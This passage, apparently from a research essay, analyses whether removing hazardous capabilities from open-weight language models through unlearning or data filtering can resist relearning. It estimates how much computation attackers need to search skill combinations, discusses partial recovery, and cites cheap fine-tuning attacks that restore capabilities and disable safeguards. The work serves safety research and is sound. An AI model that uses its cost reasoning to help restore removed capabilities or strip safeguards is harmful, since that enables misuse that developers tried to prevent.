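If each example also shows every intermediate result, and any two functions in H differ on more than a fraction ε₀ of inputs, it is enough to have

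(ln|H| + ln(T/δ))/ε₀.

For 20 steps and 1,000 functions, with δ, ε and ε₀ all at 1%, the numbers of examples are about 14,300 without the steps and 1,450 with them. The steps reduce computation by much more. A learner who tries every possibility has 1,000^20 = 10^60 chains to test without the steps, but only 20 × 1,000 single functions with them.

In practice, a model can have the right examples and still misuse them. Liu and colleagues prompted twelve open models with examples of two simple tasks and of the two combined. More examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combined task. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30. Often a model performed only one of the two tasks. Labelling each example with the step it belonged to raised Mistral 8x7B's accuracy to 87.5%, compared with 77.6% for ordinary worked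 examples.

This is a weak defence of the hardness claim because the models were small or old, they learned from prompts without fine-tuning, and an attacker can add the same labels to a textbook. The more serious gap in premise 2 is know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and never write down, but that is a shortage of data rather than a computational barrier.

### The model keeps useful skills

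1. A developer wants to keep the model's harmless skills, since people download it for those.
2. Many hazardous capabilities combine a few such skills.
3. Therefore the attacker has to find the combination but does not have to relearn the skills.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes capabilities of this kind, which arise from a combination of basic competencies and cannot be traced to particular training examples. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from training data that a filter has approved as harmless.

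A simple reduction gives the cost. Suppose the removed capability applies r skills in order, and the released model can still perform s skills. The attacker goes through the s^r possible chains and tests each on labelled examples, discarding it at the first wrong answer. If every wrong chain fails on at least half of the examples, it takes two examples or fewer, on average, to discard one. So the relearning cost R satisfies, approximately,

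R ≤ 2·s^r·c + W,

where c is the cost of running one chain on one example, and W is the cost of teaching the model to carry out a chain that the attacker already knows. W is close to zero if the attacker writes a short program that calls the model r times.

For 3 skills out of 1,000, there are 10^9 chains, and 37 labelled examples are enough to single out the right one with 99% probability. If each test took a microsecond, a blind search would take about half an hour. Language models are much slower. If each test needs 1,000 tokens from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, at about two operations per parameter per token, the search takes up to 2.8 × 10^22 operations. That is more than the roughly 2.3 × 10^22 operations needed to train a model of that size from scratch on 550 billion tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

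But attackers rarely have to search blindly. Someone who knows what the capability is for can rule out most skills. With 30 plausible skills at each step, the search would take about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor. Attackers can also identify each step separately if they have worked examples, or if a chain with one correct skill scores better than a chain with none.

| What guides the search | Candidates for 3 skills | Candidates for 10 skills |
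|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 30 plausible skills at each step | 27,000 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Visible steps or partial credit | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The search therefore takes a lot of computation only if the chain is long, the attacker can rule out few skills, and a nearly correct chain performs no better than a random one.

Some combinations of features can be relearned without a search. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues analyse a capability that is a weighted sum of features computed earlier in the network. If the developer sets all the weights to zero, the output contains no information about the answer. But this doesn't change the output's derivatives with respect to the weights for any input, so gradient descent can still use all the features. With 1,000 features and correct labels, linear regression finds the weights from little more than 1,000 examples, whichever three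 features matter.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that learning component skills gives a model a head start. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. The model scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test after training on the component skills followed by reinforcement learning on combined tasks, but only 10.5% after supervised training directly on the combined tasks.

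A developer could respond by removing the component skills as well, such as by filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data. Attackers would then have to retrain the model on those skills, but so would every legitimate user who needed them.

### Partial recovery can be enough

1. A partly restored capability can already help an attacker.
2. A bound on reaching high accuracy does not rule out partial success.
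3. Therefore a useful bound has to rule out partial success as well.

Parities and pseudorandom functions meet this requirement, since an attacker can't reach even 51% accuracy on them. Realistic capabilities probably can't meet it, because the plausible versions of such a capability give many of the same answers. If all the versions agree on 70% of the questions, an attacker can answer at least 70% correctly without any training data by giving the shared answers.

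A test score may also miss part of what survives or returns. *Position* (2026), which argues that people overuse the term "machine unlearning", says that reasoning skills and habits of tool use can extend well beyond the examples that taught them. It also says that harmless further training can bring back factual knowledge that a model no longer states directly.

Some capabilities, however, are worthless unless they are complete. The earlier twenty-step procedure, with 60% accuracy per step, would take about 27,000 attempts on average to complete. That could stop an attacker if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work. But if the attacker can check each step before starting the next, they need only about 33 single-step attempts on average. A bound that allows partial success is therefore acceptable only where the attacker gets no feedback until the end.

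### Hardness proofs for more realistic tasks

The best argument for transfer comes from tasks that resemble a language model's work more than parity does. Wang and colleagues study reasoning chains that combine facts in the prompt with facts in the weights. In their example, the prompt includes two facts, that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question of what day John plays. The weights must supply the fact that a quarterback plays football.

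The formal version has N items and k rounds. Each round reshuffles the items twice, first with a hidden permutation π_i, which represents stored knowledge, and then with a permutation σ_i from the prompt. The answer for a starting item x is

(σ_k ∘ π_k ∘ … ∘ σ_1 ∘ π_1)(x).

A transformer with about log k layers can compute this, and a number of examples proportional to kN log N is enough to determine the hidden permutations. But a statistical-query learner needs N^(Ω(k)) queries or a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. The theorem assumes that prompts and starting items are uniformly random, that the learner must work for any hidden permutations, and that it gets only the final answers to chains of the full length k.

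This task answers the objection about retained skills, because replacing even one hidden permutation with a random one reduces accuracy to guessing, on average, so there is no partial credit. But it is a worse model of a long technical procedure than it might seem, because the hardness disappears once the data include shorter chains. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simplified transformer then needs roughly k⁴N⁶ examples, whether it trains on the short chains first or on all lengths at once. For 10 items and 32 rounds, that is about 10^12, compared with 10^32 for N^k, ignoring constants. In a hazardous procedure, the short chains are often ordinary facts that the developer wants to keep, so deleting only the long chains would leave the attacker with the training data that makes the task easy.

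Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, prove a hardness result for learning semiautomata. A semiautomaton has N states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input letter. An instrument whose settings change with every command works this way. The learner sees the starting state, the full sequence of input letters and the final state.

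In the hard family, each letter stands for a swap of two states. For every machine and every letter, a separate coin flip determines whether the letter performs its swap or does nothing. The probability that two such machines are in the same state after a random word of T letters differs from 1/N by at most (1 − 1/(2N))^T. If T is of order N² ln N, this gives N! machines that are almost uncorrelated.

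With 20 states and a tolerance of 10⁻³, the bound is about 6 × 10^10 queries, which training a network with a billion weights would use in 64 steps. With 30 states, the bound is about 5 × 10^24 queries, or 5 × 10^15 steps. The 30-state construction needs an alphabet of about 1.9 million letters and words about 4,500 letters long, which is a lot for a machine with 30 states.

The theorem assumes uniformly random words and starting states, and a learner that must work for every machine in the class. An attacker who can choose the inputs has a much easier task. A one-letter word, run from a suitable starting state, shows whether that letter performs its swap, so 1.9 million such inputs reveal the whole machine. Giapitzakis and colleagues suggest that curriculum learning or reinforcement learning might also overcome the hardness, though they do not test this.

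The most recent example concerns search engines. Many represent documents as vectors computed in advance, and use a trained network, the query encoder, to map each query to a vector near those of the relevant documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on 20 datasets. On nearly all of them, well-chosen query vectors would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents, but the encoders mostly found less than half for new queries, even after fine-tuning.

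Wikum and colleagues construct an artificial task to show that computational hardness could cause such a gap. Each search query is a uniformly random string of P bits that indicate which keywords it contains. A hidden rule turns the string into a short code, where each bit is the parity of a secret set of keywords. The relevant documents are those whose codes are close to the query's. A small network with one hidden layer can retrieve them perfectly, but a statistical-query learner that must work for every hidden rule needs 2^(Ω(P)) statistical queries to beat random retrieval. For 300 keywords, 1,024 documents, a tolerance of 10⁻³ and a 50% chance of success, their formula gives about 6 × 10^17 statistical queries.

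With 600 individual examples, however, Gaussian elimination almost certainly finds the rule. Wikum and colleagues point this out and call the construction contrived. Their experiments also do not show that real encoders fail for the same reason. On one synthetic dataset, a fine-tuned encoder that uses a single vector per query found 6.8% of the relevant documents for new queries, while a model with a different architecture, which uses several vectors, found 99.8%.

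### Secrets that few people know

A capability may also depend on details that only a few people know, such as the exact conditions of an industrial process. Twelve settings with eight possible values each give 2^36 combinations (about 7 × 10^10). Unpublished settings like these look more like a cryptographic key, and the objection that hazardous knowledge is already in print does not apply to them.

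Computational hardness would matter here only if the attacker could see the results of using the secret but had no access to the settings or any intermediate measurements. The attacker needs the results as training data, and wouldn't have to learn the settings if a leaked manual listed them.

Even if an attacker sees only the results of each test, they might learn the settings quickly, because physical processes usually respond gradually. If a value closer to the right one gives a better product, and the settings don't interact much, the attacker can tune them one at a time with at most 96 tests. This wouldn't work for a cipher key, because a key with one wrong bit works no better than a random key. Passwords and encryption keys are real examples of such all-or-nothing secrets, but a developer can protect them by leaving them out of the training data.

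### Choosing how the model represents a capability

A developer cannot change the facts of biology but can influence how a model stores them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, which steers what the model learns about a topic into designated parameters during training. In tests on biology articles from Wikipedia, it balanced removing the topic against keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. It also resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike traditional unlearning methods, though it reduced computing efficiency. Concentrating the knowledge in one place makes it easier to remove cleanly but doesn't make the function itself harder to learn, so even complete removal would leave the attacker in the same position as with a model that never saw the topic.

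Training the model to handle hazardous questions only in encrypted form would fail for the same reason as the masked table of answers, since the attacker can fine-tune on plain questions and answers.

The remaining option is to change the retained skills so that they no longer help with the hazardous task, but this conflicts with ordinary use. Suppose users must be able to teach the model any harmless combination of three retained skills within B training steps. If the hazardous task is also a combination of three retained skills, and nothing in the training process distinguishes the two kinds of task, then relearning it also takes at most B steps. The hazardous task can be harder to relearn than harmless tasks are to learn only if it requires an ingredient that they do not, and the developer removes that ingredient.

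How often such an ingredient exists is an empirical question. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless tasks in the same field share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so training a model against the hazardous tasks also damages its performance on the harmless ones. The paper's method tries to isolate the harmless part by finding the main directions of the model's activations on harmless questions from the same field. Casper and colleagues say it is unresolved whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive cybersecurity.

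Removing a broader set of skills soon affects many of ordinary users' tasks. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills and each harmless task needs five of them, chosen at random. Removing one skill affects 0.5% of the tasks, but removing 100 affects 41%. An attacker would have to relearn only the removed skills that the hazardous task requires.

### Aiming for a smaller increase in cost

Exponential hardness may be an unrealistic goal. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. The Google DeepMind paper also says that merely making a capability harder to restore would reduce risk, particularly for closed models behind an API.

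Cryptographers have settled for polynomial gaps before. In a scheme Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, two people who each do about n units of work agree on a key that an eavesdropper needs about n² units to find. No such gap is possible for relearning a publicly documented capability, because the attacker's work cannot exceed K, the work of training from scratch. A developer can hope at most to bring the attacker's work close to K.

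For small models this would not be a large sum. The 17-hour attack on the Deep Ignorance models used two processors, so it cost about $85 at an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour. Training the model from scratch took about 1,800 times as many tokens, which would cost around $150,000 at the same price per token. That might deter an individual but not a well-funded group. The maximum cost is much higher for frontier models, which are far more expensive to train.

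The measured gains are well below this ceiling. Rathi and Radford credit the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues with ten times the robustness of the best safeguards added after training. But a tenfold increase in the price of an attack makes little difference if the attack cost only a few dollars to begin with. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the attack will also return to its old price after about eight years, and the developer cannot strengthen a model that is already public.

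Only the first successful attacker has to pay to restore the capability. Once somebody shares the restored model, everyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A higher cost still reduces the number of people who could be first, which helps if few groups have both the money and the motive.

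Proving that an attacker must do even a modest amount of work would also be difficult. The theorem by Rosati and colleagues on undoing curvature defences gives only an upper limit on that work, whereas a guarantee needs a lower one. The statistical-query bounds are lower limits, but they require a lot of hidden structure even for a small guarantee. Each training step on a network with a billion weights counts as a billion queries, so forcing the attacker through just 1,000 steps requires a bound of 10^12 queries. At a tolerance τ of 10⁻³, the general formula of (dτ² − 1)/2 queries then requires d, the number of nearly uncorrelated versions of the capability that the attacker can't choose among, to be about 2 × 10^18. That is about 2^61 versions, which is more uncertainty than in the 56-bit key of DES, an old encryption standard.
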